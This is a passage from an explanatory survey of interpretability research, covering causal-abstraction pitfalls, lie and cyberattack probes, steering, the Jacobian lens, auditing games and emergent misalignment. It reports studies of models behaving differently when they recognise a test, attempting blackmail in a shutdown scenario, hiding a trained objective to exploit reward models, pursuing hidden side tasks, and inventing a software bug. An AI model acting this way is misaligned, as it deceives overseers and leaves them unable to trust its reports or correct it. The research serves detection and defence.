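An average score can also be hard to interpret, because an account that matches on 80% of pairs might be slightly unreliable everywhere, or perfect for some inputs and useless for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, sort inputs into those the account explains well and those it doesn't, and look for what distinguishes the two groups. On a small logic task, they recovered an account from scratch by repeating this process.

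Another approach is to compare many accounts at once. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) starts with 64 candidate accounts of a small image network and uses interventions to eliminate them. The search stops when all the remaining candidates predict the same output for every intervention up to a chosen size. Those predictions are guaranteed to be right, but only if the true account was among the original 64. The guarantee is useful because ordinary observation could not reveal the right account. In one comparison, the account the task was designed around mispredicted 52% of interventions that changed at most two variables.

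### When any algorithm fits any network

A more basic problem concerns the translation between the network and the simple model. Rotating the axes is a simple translation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows far more complicated ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if nothing restricts the translation, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs it, under five conditions:

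- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network is big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gets the task right.

Large language models roughly meet most of these on tasks they can do. The result might be true because a translation can work like a lookup table. Each activation vector in the adding network identifies its input, so for the base (1, 2, 3) with S changed to 9, the table can list a vector that makes the network output 12. It can do the same for every other combination, even if the network never adds a and b, because the table does the addition and the network only supplies a vector for each answer. A table like this could just as easily support an account that starts with b + c.

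Sutter and colleagues then showed that a computer can learn such translations in practice. Their task was choosing between "Mary" and "John", and their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. They tested it on open models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. The two smallest never learned the task. Yet a flexible translation matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size before training, when their weights were random. A random network hasn't learned any procedure for choosing names, so the match must have come largely from the translation. Linear translations, such as rotations, reached a near-perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance on the task.

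Decades ago, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on a loose definition of computing, almost any object runs every program, because someone can always label the object's states to match the program's. Others replied that the object's parts must also cause one another to change in the right way. The new theorem shows that even this requirement is too weak if researchers can choose the labels freely.

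Researchers could allow only linear translations, but then they might miss information that a network stores in another way. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small networks trained to repeat sequences, which store each symbol as the direction of a vector and the symbol's place in the sequence as the vector's length. In 2025 they knew of no variable stored nonlinearly in a large pretrained language model, but nobody has shown that there are none. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a translation should be, and recommend deciding case by case.

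Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but argue that an explanation should predict what a system will do in new situations as well as match it. Suppose a child solves the puzzle about pairs with shapes and faces. If she is really comparing the two pairs, she should also be able to solve it with arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. A translation built to fit shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite research in which variables found with linear translations helped predict how models handled altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices with the currency changed to Turkish lira.

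Sutter and colleagues' results support this standard. Their flexible translations worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the test used names that weren't in the training set. Geiger, Harding and Icard also suggest that such translations are very hard to find in practice, which is less convincing. In the pairs task, accuracy stayed near 50% for one algorithm but was nearly perfect for the others, so researchers can't count on a false account being hard to fit.

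### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

The same problem affects the more common practice of replacing a network's activity with a simpler version and checking that the outputs stay the same. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this practice on small language models trained on nested brackets, such as "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open. The researchers simplified the vectors that determine which earlier bracket the model attends to.

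With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Anyone using the simplified model as an explanation would have underestimated what the original could do. Friedman and colleagues think the simplified vectors kept broad information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lost finer details that the original needed for harder cases.

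Another simplification, which forced the model to attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, erred in the opposite direction. It closely matched the original model on both familiar and unfamiliar arrangements of brackets, but did slightly better than the original when brackets were nested more deeply than in training. So a simplification that matches the model on one out-of-distribution test may not match it on another.

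The team also trained models on functions written in Java. Simplifying their attention heads changed more predictions in other programming languages than in Java. The largest gaps included cases where the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. After the team simplified one head, the original and simplified models agreed on 75% of these cases in Java but on as few as 61% in another language. Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, so simplified models don't do worse on every kind of new data. All these models were small, and the team simplified one component at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger errors.

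Friedman and colleagues point to a parallel in research on the retina, where scientists long relied on simple images such as bars and grids. Some retinal neurons respond only to an object that moves differently from its background. A description of those neurons' responses to bars could not have revealed this, however well it fitted the data.

### Swaps that open a new route

A swap can also produce the right answer by a route the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units and simply copies its input, x. The units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

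0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3 = x

Unit 3 carries the signal. Unit 1 varies with the input, but no later unit uses it. Unit 2 could affect the output, but it is always 0.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the units hold (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally adds 2 to each of them, so the base run now holds (3, 2, 1). The output is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, as if the swap had replaced the input, but unit 3, which normally carries the signal, hasn't changed. The output changed because the swap used the variation in unit 1 to switch on unit 2.

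The researchers found what looks like a real case in GPT-2 Small, again on the task with two names. In a layer of neurons that seemed to contribute little to the task, they searched for a direction that carried the order of the names. Swapping along the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but swapping the entire layer didn't reduce it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that later layers can't read, the effect fell to 13.5%. By contrast, a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, which on average made the model favor the wrong name, and the same removal lowered this only to 127.5%.

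In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such results illusions and show that the correction can also reject a good account. In the toy network, lowering unit 2 by 1 while raising unit 3 by 2 leaves the output unchanged, so part of unit 3's own direction counts as unreadable. Removing that part changes the result of a swap along unit 3 from 5 to 1.8, although both sides agree that unit 3 carries the signal. They also note that swaps along the suspicious direction in GPT-2 flipped the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they would treat as a failure to find anything. In their own work on another model, swaps produced the predicted answer about 85% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share the signal, so one that shifts the preference by half is important even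 if it can't flip the answer alone.

Wu and colleagues are right that the correction isn't a reliable test by itself. The result for the entire layer is harder to dismiss, because that swap gives the layer exactly the activity it would have had on the source input, and it still didn't move the model toward the other name. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that two parts of the layer could be canceling each other out, but they think this is unlikely to happen in as many layers as their results would require. A researcher should be suspicious when swapping part of a layer has a larger effect than swapping all of it.

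### Finding a fact and changing it

Suppose researchers suspect that certain weights in a language model store the location of the Eiffel Tower, and changing those weights makes the model say that the tower is in Rome. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) argues that this result is incomplete evidence that they found the right place, though many researchers have treated such results as confirmation. The successful edit doesn't show that edits work better where the signs of the fact are stronger, that these weights are necessary, or that they are the best ones to edit.

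They found that an edit can work even in weights where the fact doesn't appear to be stored. Makelov and colleagues suggest this may be because the edit opens a new route to the output, much like the swap along units 1 and 2.

### Tests for a coarse account

A coarse account doesn't have to mention every neuron to explain what a network does. But it has to give the right answers about what would happen if something changed, and it has to do so because of how the network works and not because of how researchers fitted the account to it. Several tests can help to establish this:

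1. **Rivals:** The account predicts the results of swaps in cases where other plausible accounts predict something different.
2. **Failures:** Researchers can say which inputs the account gets wrong, as well as how often it is right on average.
3. **Controls:** The same method, with an equally flexible translation, doesn't find the account in a network with random weights.
4. **New inputs:** The account still holds on several kinds of input unlike those used to fit it, such as new names, new arrangements or deeper nesting.
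5. **Normal states:** The swaps put the network into states that it also reaches on ordinary inputs.
6. **Purpose:** If people want to use the account to edit or control the network, they have tested it for that use directly.

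## Can readings of a model's internal activity detect or change unsafe behavior?

A safety team doesn't always need an explanation that passes all of these tests. A company that wants to block requests for help with cyberattacks, for example, may need only a detector that accurately flags them. Researchers have built many detectors that read models' activations, and they use similar readings to change what models do.

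### Probes and steering vectors

To train a probe, researchers collect labeled examples of two kinds, such as lies and honest answers. They run the model on each one, record its activations, and adjust the probe's coefficients until its scores fit the labels. The usual method converts each score into a probability that the answer is a lie:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The loss is −log p for a lie and −log(1 − p) for an honest answer. A score of 2 gives p = 0.88, so the loss is 0.13 if the answer is a lie and 2.13 if it's honest. Confident mistakes therefore change the coefficients the most. The model's own weights stay fixed. The model computes the activations anyway, so running a probe adds almost no computation.

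An even simpler way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another:

v = mean activation on lies − mean activation on honest answers

Steering adds some multiple of v to the activations while the model runs:

x′ = x + αv

Suppose the averages are (3, 1) for lies and (1, 2) for honest answers, so v is (2, −1). If the stream is (2, 3) and α is −0.5, steering changes the stream to (1, 3.5), and the readout v·x falls from 1 to −1.5. But v includes every average difference between the two sets of examples, so if the lies were also shorter, steering along v might change the length of the model's answers as well as their honesty.

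In 2023, Zou and colleagues named research that starts from such directions "representation engineering". They drew on the population view in neuroscience. A researcher picks a concept such as honesty, writes prompts that differ in it, and looks for a direction that tracks the concept or changes the behavior, rather than building up from neurons and circuits. Finding such a direction doesn't show how the model computes or uses the concept.

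### Probes that detect lies

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained linear probes on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, using simple examples of honesty and deception. They then tested whether the probes could detect deception in more realistic cases, such as the model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test.

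They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Their probe scored between 0.96 and 0.999, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chats, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. They still considered this too weak to be a robust defense.

A perfect score can also be misleading. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small model's lies about 12 facts in one subject, such as geography. The probe then separated lies from honest answers perfectly in two other subjects. But the lies followed the same template in every subject, so the probe may have learned to recognize the template.

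In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used a much more varied set of 163,016 transcripts, of 28 kinds, to train probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. This definition excludes misleading truths and avoids having to judge a model's intentions. In the training data, a statement usually counts as a lie if it contradicts something earlier in the transcript, such as a software tool's output. Many transcripts end with a question like "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply that is either true or false.

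They tested the probes on AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In some runs, they told the agent to pursue a hidden side task that the user hadn't asked for. After each step, they inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

In one set of tests, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor, a language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The difference was much larger when only 1% false alarms were allowed. On Alibaba's largest Qwen3.5 model, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3. The researchers set the alarm threshold using the test data, so the false-alarm rate could differ on other data. The agents were also following instructions to misbehave,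 and the internal activity of a model that misbehaves without such instructions may be different.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested cases that no one could judge from the text alone. They trained a model to steer business customers toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with free users. If this model denies having the goal, it is lying, but a model without the goal could truthfully say the same words. For business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials with 2% false alarms. When free users asked the same model about the goal, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the model may, in a sense, not believe it has the goal when talking to free users.

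A lie probe can therefore miss a hidden goal if a tester asks about it in the wrong setting. It may also add little to what the tester could learn by asking the model directly whether it lied. Across eight models with hidden goals, the median AUROC was 0.908 for the most flexible probe and 0.913 for a simple measure of how strongly the model favored admitting or denying that it had lied. The probes distinguish true denials from false ones but don't explain why the model lies or how it decides to.

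### Probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind now uses probes outside the laboratory to check requests to its Gemini models for signs of cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind these probes. They classify what the user is asking for rather than Gemini's own intentions.

The main difficulty was long prompts. A simple linear probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose an attack of 100 tokens scores 10 per token, but the 900,000 tokens of harmless code around it score −1 each. The average is about −0.999, so the probe misses the attack. Using the highest token score instead would catch it, but a long harmless prompt has many more chances to contain a high score by accident. One probe that did this wrongly flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

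The researchers chose a compromise for further study, a probe that takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. They compared it with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read each prompt and judged whether it was an attack.

| Kind of prompt | Error | Averaging probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | False alarm | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
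| Harmless questions about security | False alarm | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Ordinary long prompts | False alarm | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks | Miss | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks inside long prompts | Miss | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks that develop over a conversation | Miss | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks another model disguised as stories | Miss | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

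The new design fixed the problem with long prompts, even though it was trained only on short ones. It helped much less with disguised attacks. Readings of a model's activity can fail on new kinds of data or when someone is trying to defeat them.

A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that reads each prompt, so a system can use the probe for clear cases and the language model only for uncertain ones. When Kramár and colleagues sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

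### When bad cases are rare

Even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms if most cases are harmless. Suppose a company checks a million conversations, of which 10 are truly dangerous. A probe that catches 95% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others gives:

real cases caught: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

The company would get about 10,000 alarms, of which 9 or 10 would be real. It could hardly block every user who triggered one, and reviewing the alarms at five minutes each would take a person more than 800 hours.

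A second check with the same error rates would cut the false alarms to about 100, alongside 9 real cases, if its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's. But a language model used as the second check may misclassify some of the same prompts as the probe, so the actual improvement could be smaller. Kramár and colleagues addressed the problem partly by counting a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they chose their threshold.

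False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because each run has many steps. If a probe has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, independently of the others, it will wrongly flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of harmless 100-step runs. False alarms probably cluster within runs, which would lower that figure, but the error rate per step is still a poor guide to the error rate per run.

### Sparse features against simple probes

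Google DeepMind's interpretability group tested whether sparse features make better probes and reported disappointing results in March 2025. In theory, a probe built from a few features with clear meanings should be less likely to rely on an accident of the training data. Later that year, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the group wrote that it had expected sparse probes to work better on new kinds of data, but that this mostly turned out to be false.

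Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They compared sparse features with standard methods when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced, data were mislabeled, or test inputs differed from the training data. Sparse features sometimes did better on individual data sets, but adding them to a collection of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

One likely reason is that a sparse autoencoder discards information, such as the possible faint sign of French in the earlier toy example. A probe on the original activations could learn from its labels to use that sign. The autoencoder is trained without labels, so nothing in its training identifies which small details a later task will need.

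More recent work has mostly improved probes in other ways. Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results by adding training data, and results were still improving at about 153,000 transcripts. Their more flexible probes, which combine many tokens and layers, did especially well on Kimi K3. Sparse features have a clearer advantage when researchers don't know what to look for and so have no labels. That advantage matters more for finding unknown causes than for building an alarm.

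### Steering character and emotion

In 2025 Chen and colleagues identified directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy, malice and a tendency to make things up. They called these directions persona vectors. To find each one, they gave the model instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, and took the difference between its average activations as it answered under each kind of instruction. Adding the vector to the model's activations made it show more of the trait. They could also use the vector to monitor training, because movement along it predicted changes in the model's character.

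Adding a harmful trait's vector during training reduced how much of the trait the model acquired, probably because the vector already produced the change that training would otherwise have made through the weights. This goes further than detection, since it identifies a direction that can change behavior and predicts how training will affect that behavior. It doesn't explain which computations produce the trait.

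In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reitz (2026), in *What Functional Emotion Actually Means*, counts 171 of them and reports that strengthening the one for desperation made the model more likely to attempt blackmail. This suggests that the representation can influence what Claude does as well as reflect what the text is about.

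However, these directions can represent the emotions of the user, a fictional character or the assistant. High activity along the desperation direction therefore doesn't show that Claude is desperate, even in a purely functional sense. A monitor would have to identify whose desperation the model is representing.

Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, written for readers of neurobiology, says the goal of studying these models is to explain, in concepts people can understand, how their pieces work together. The emotion vectors are a step toward that goal because they connect a familiar concept to a change in behavior, but the steps between desperation and a decision to blackmail someone are still unexplained.

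### A model that recognizes a test

The most practical use of steering so far has been in alignment testing. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the measured rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to 0%. Google DeepMind's interpretability group explains that the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction representing this recognition from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%.

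Anthropic looked for such directions using sparse features related to evaluations and pairs of prompts that called a scenario either fictional or real, according to *Tim Hua's Shortform*. The simplest method, taking a direction from a single pair of prompts, worked best. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the effects of steering on scenarios designed to tempt the model and on longer simulated conversations. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that steering greatly reduced how often Claude mentioned being tested, but increased misaligned behavior only in some cases.

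The 8% rate comes from an altered model on particular tests, so it doesn't estimate how often Claude misbehaves in ordinary use. It does show that the original 0% was not good evidence of safety. Researchers have to rule out other effects of steering, such as making the model less careful in general, before they attribute the increase to the loss of test recognition. The DeepMind group calls this a core difficulty. Even if that attribution is right, it identifies only one influence on the model's choice and doesn't explain how the model recognizes a test or acts on that recognition.

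The problem remained in June 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, and that the model mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models did. Anthropic had so far found modest effects on the model's behavior.

### Reading unspoken words

A probe detects only the concept it was trained to detect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which needs no labeled examples. It turns an activation into a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later.

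An older method, the logit lens, takes activations from a middle layer and treats them as if they came from the last one. This works badly in earlier layers, where the model may represent the same concept along different directions. The Jacobian lens corrects for that by measuring how small changes at one layer affect the last layer. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of a token with itself or a later one:

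J = average of (change in final activation ÷ small change in activation at this layer)

They then calculate a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = U × J × h

Here h is the activation, and U is the table the model uses to convert its final activations into scores. The formula leaves out a rescaling step.

Suppose h has two numbers. Raising the first by 0.01 raises the eventual score for "spider" by 0.03 in one context and by 0.01 in another. Raising the second by 0.01 raises the score by 0.01 in one context and lowers it by 0.01 in the other. The average effects per unit are 2 and 0, so the lens direction for "spider" is (2, 0). For an activation of (1.5, 4), the lens score for "spider" is 1.5 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 3.

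Averaging across contexts keeps consistent effects and cancels inconsistent ones. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the lens favors directions with large, consistent effects, even when they account for very little of the variation in activity. Principal component analysis could easily miss such directions.

Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, it displayed "spider", a word that was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the expected answer on 70% of 50 prompts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. This explains one step by identifying a concept that the model uses to reach its answer, but it doesn't explain how the model gets from webs to "spider".

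### A workspace like the brain's?

The researchers got many of their predictions from global workspace theory, an account of conscious access in the brain. According to the theory, many specialized processes run in parallel without our awareness, and only a little of their information enters a shared workspace. Many other processes can then use that information, so a person can report it, reason with it or apply it to a new task.

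Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in Claude. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 lens directions were meaningfully active, and together they accounted for less than 10% of the variation in activity. They use the term "J-space" for the states that a few of these directions can describe. To test whether the J-space mattered more than the rest of the activity, they built representations of unspoken concepts without using the lens and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the outside part, which contained most of the variation, did so on 28%, and on 6% when they kept the concept from re-entering the J-space.

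Claude doesn't use the J-space for everything. When Claude was given a Spanish passage, the lens displayed "Spanish" whatever the task was. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" made Claude name the wrong language, or answer "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish. So the same information can be present during two tasks, while changing the lens directions for it affects only one.

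The theory also predicts "ignition", a sudden commitment to one interpretation of an unclear input. To test this, the researchers mixed the input vectors for two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations changed gradually with the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them.

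The match with the brain is incomplete. Broadcasting in the brain involves loops that a language model lacks within a single pass, and the researchers did not find the separate specialized processes that global workspace theory describes. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see several close similarities in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Gurnee's team takes no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. For interpretability, the more useful result is that a theory about brains led to model experiments that could have failed.

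### Using the lens on unsafe behavior

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair. Before Claude wrote anything, the lens displayed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional". The last two suggested that Claude recognized the scenario as artificial.

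Removing the directions for words like "fake" and "scenario" reduced the share of runs in which Claude said it was in a test from 71% to 3%. Claude attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 altered runs, or about 7%, up from 0 of 180. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 12%. In most of the altered runs, Claude still refused and gave ethical reasons, so recognizing the test was not the only thing preventing blackmail.

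*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited from an outside researcher, offers a simpler possible explanation for part of this. Removing the directions may just make Claude less likely to write words such as "test". Writing that it is in a test may make Claude more likely to act accordingly, so preventing the words could change its behavior even if the silent recognition had little effect. The reviewer still expects the silent recognition to have some effect, because Claude never attempted blackmail in the original runs, even when it didn't mention a test.

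The lens also revealed signs of a goal that researchers had deliberately trained into another model. The model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that scored its answers, and to hide this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words for this model even when the user asked for 17 times 23, but never for a comparison model. These words would be a useful clue for someone who didn't know about the goal, but that person would still have to work out what they meant.

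The researchers then used the idea of a workspace to change behavior through training. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it on written reflections that applied Anthropic's principles. They later tested it without asking it to reflect. One test used transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. On a scale from 0 for admitting this to 1 for presenting the bug as real, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training.

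Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection brought the trained model's score back up to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. This is good evidence that the training worked largely through those directions. In a second test, which gave the model secret instructions to deceive users, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing similar directions reversed only part of that improvement and also made the untrained model more deceptive, so the directions explain the effect of training less completely in this test.

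### Better lenses and remaining blind spots

The lens is easy to reproduce on some models. The invited reviewer and two collaborators built one for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 short prompts and reproduced several of the main results, including some swaps between languages. Their poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of setup mistakes or because the model was less capable. On questions that required an intermediate fact, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate fact. The reviewer thinks the questions may have been too easy because they used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related.

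*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers on one measure, even with 150 text sequences instead of 30. GPT-2 is old and small, and nobody knows how large a model has to be before it develops a workspace. Until researchers find out, a good result on Claude is not enough reason to trust the lens on another model.

Several groups have tried to make the readings less noisy. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how the J-lens traces effects backward through the model, and finds some relevant concepts that the original misses. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) proposes using only the pairs of positions with the strongest effects, since the others mostly add noise. The J++ lens, which Anthropic described in October 2026, incorporates the R-lens. It also divides activations into groups, calculates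 a separate Jacobian for each group, and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

Even with these improvements, the lens is still limited to single tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, appears as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. Sparse features don't have this restriction, and some of them may match the model's own workspace directions more closely than the lens does. A list of words also leaves out how the concepts are related. "Threat", "executive" and "shutdown" could describe an executive threatening to shut Claude down or Claude threatening an executive to prevent a shutdown.

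According to the reviewer, the lens can show which variables a model is keeping track of, but usually not the algorithms that compute or use them. A possible exception comes from Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases. On ambiguous sentences, the lens displayed tokens meaning "what does this mean", and suppressing them made the model less likely to recognize puns and other wordplay. These tokens may represent a procedure that the model is about to carry out, though the reviewer cautions that they could just indicate confusion.

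## Can coarse tools find out why a model misbehaved?

Probes work when researchers already know what to look for, which they often don't after a model misbehaves unexpectedly. For example, early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Anyone reading the replies could detect this, but couldn't tell from them why it happened.

A tool can help with a case like this in three ways. It can suggest a hypothesis, such as that the model represents the user as a Russian speaker. It can let researchers test that hypothesis by changing the model's internal activity and checking whether the replies return to English. Or it can show how the model gets from an English prompt to a Russian reply. Current tools mostly help with suggesting hypotheses, sometimes with testing them, and rarely with showing how the model produces the reply.

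### A model with a hidden objective

Researchers can test these tools on a model whose problem they created themselves. In 2025 Marks and colleagues introduced auditing games, in which investigators try to discover something a model learned in training but doesn't reveal when asked.

One of these games uses a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose training Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe. The model first learned from text that included invented documents about a fake University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the AI systems that score a model's answers during training. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, while others could hurt people, such as a bias against recommending a doctor. The model then learned to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

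An auditor might easily notice chocolate in a strange recipe. To win, though, the auditor has to discover that the model's odd behaviors are all ways of knowingly exploiting errors in reward models.

Bricken and colleagues gave this job to AI agents. The agents could succeed using sparse features from an autoencoder trained on the same text as the model, including the fake documents, but failed when the autoencoder's training text left those documents out. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search the training text. When a feature is active, the auditor can look up the passages that activate it most, and some of those passages reveal the answer.

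Anyone who has the training data can also search it directly. In a later version of the game, agents that could search only the first-stage text often searched for something like "reward model" and found the fake documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed the problem came from the second stage and mostly looked there. But a real model's misbehavior may not come from any specific set of documents, and then neither kind of search would reveal the cause.

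In this game, sparse features provided a hypothesis, but largely by leading to a document that stated it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text produced features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the objective behind them.

### Bad advice that changes a model's character

Sparse features have been more useful for explaining emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave in many other situations. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

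*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

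Car maintenance has little to do with robbing banks, so the team looked for what had changed inside the model:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o.
2. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after the bad training, and measured how much each feature's average activation rose.
3. They took 1,000 of the features that rose most and steered the original model with each one.
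4. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.
5. They read the texts that activated each of these ten features, to work out what it represented.

The feature with the most control over misalignment represented a "toxic persona", but it ranked only tenth by how much it rose. A researcher who stopped at the second step could easily have blamed one of the nine features that rose more.

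Steering toward the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad advice. The feature also distinguished the study's misaligned models from its aligned ones, and sometimes revealed a problem before the usual tests did. Researchers can therefore hypothesize that training on bad advice pushes a model toward a malicious character, and test this by steering.

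But the toxic persona is only part of the explanation. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features that had become less active after the bad training. The feature whose activity fell most was normally most active at the start of the assistant's replies, and seemed to represent the model's usual helpful character. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model tested, while keeping incoherent answers below 1%.

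But many of the features that best restored good behavior did not make the original model very misaligned when suppressed. An intervention can therefore fix a problem without identifying its cause, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin.

The method also requires a copy of the model from before the bad training. In another case study, OpenAI did without this copy and used only a model that had learned to give bad health advice. The researchers collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one aligned and one misaligned response to the same prompt. They looked for features that contributed more to the misaligned answers, then tested those features by steering.

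A feature found by comparing the two models might only describe the result of the training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by identifying a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists. It also compares them with random directions, which matters because a strong push in almost any direction might disrupt a model.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of such features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models. They searched a million web documents for text connected to the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These stories are a plausible source, but a firmer test would be to train a model without them and see whether the features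 still appear.

Researchers have good intervention evidence for persona features, but they still can't explain how wrong advice about cars strengthens a malicious persona, or how that persona leads to a particular answer about robbing a bank.

### Asking questions about activations

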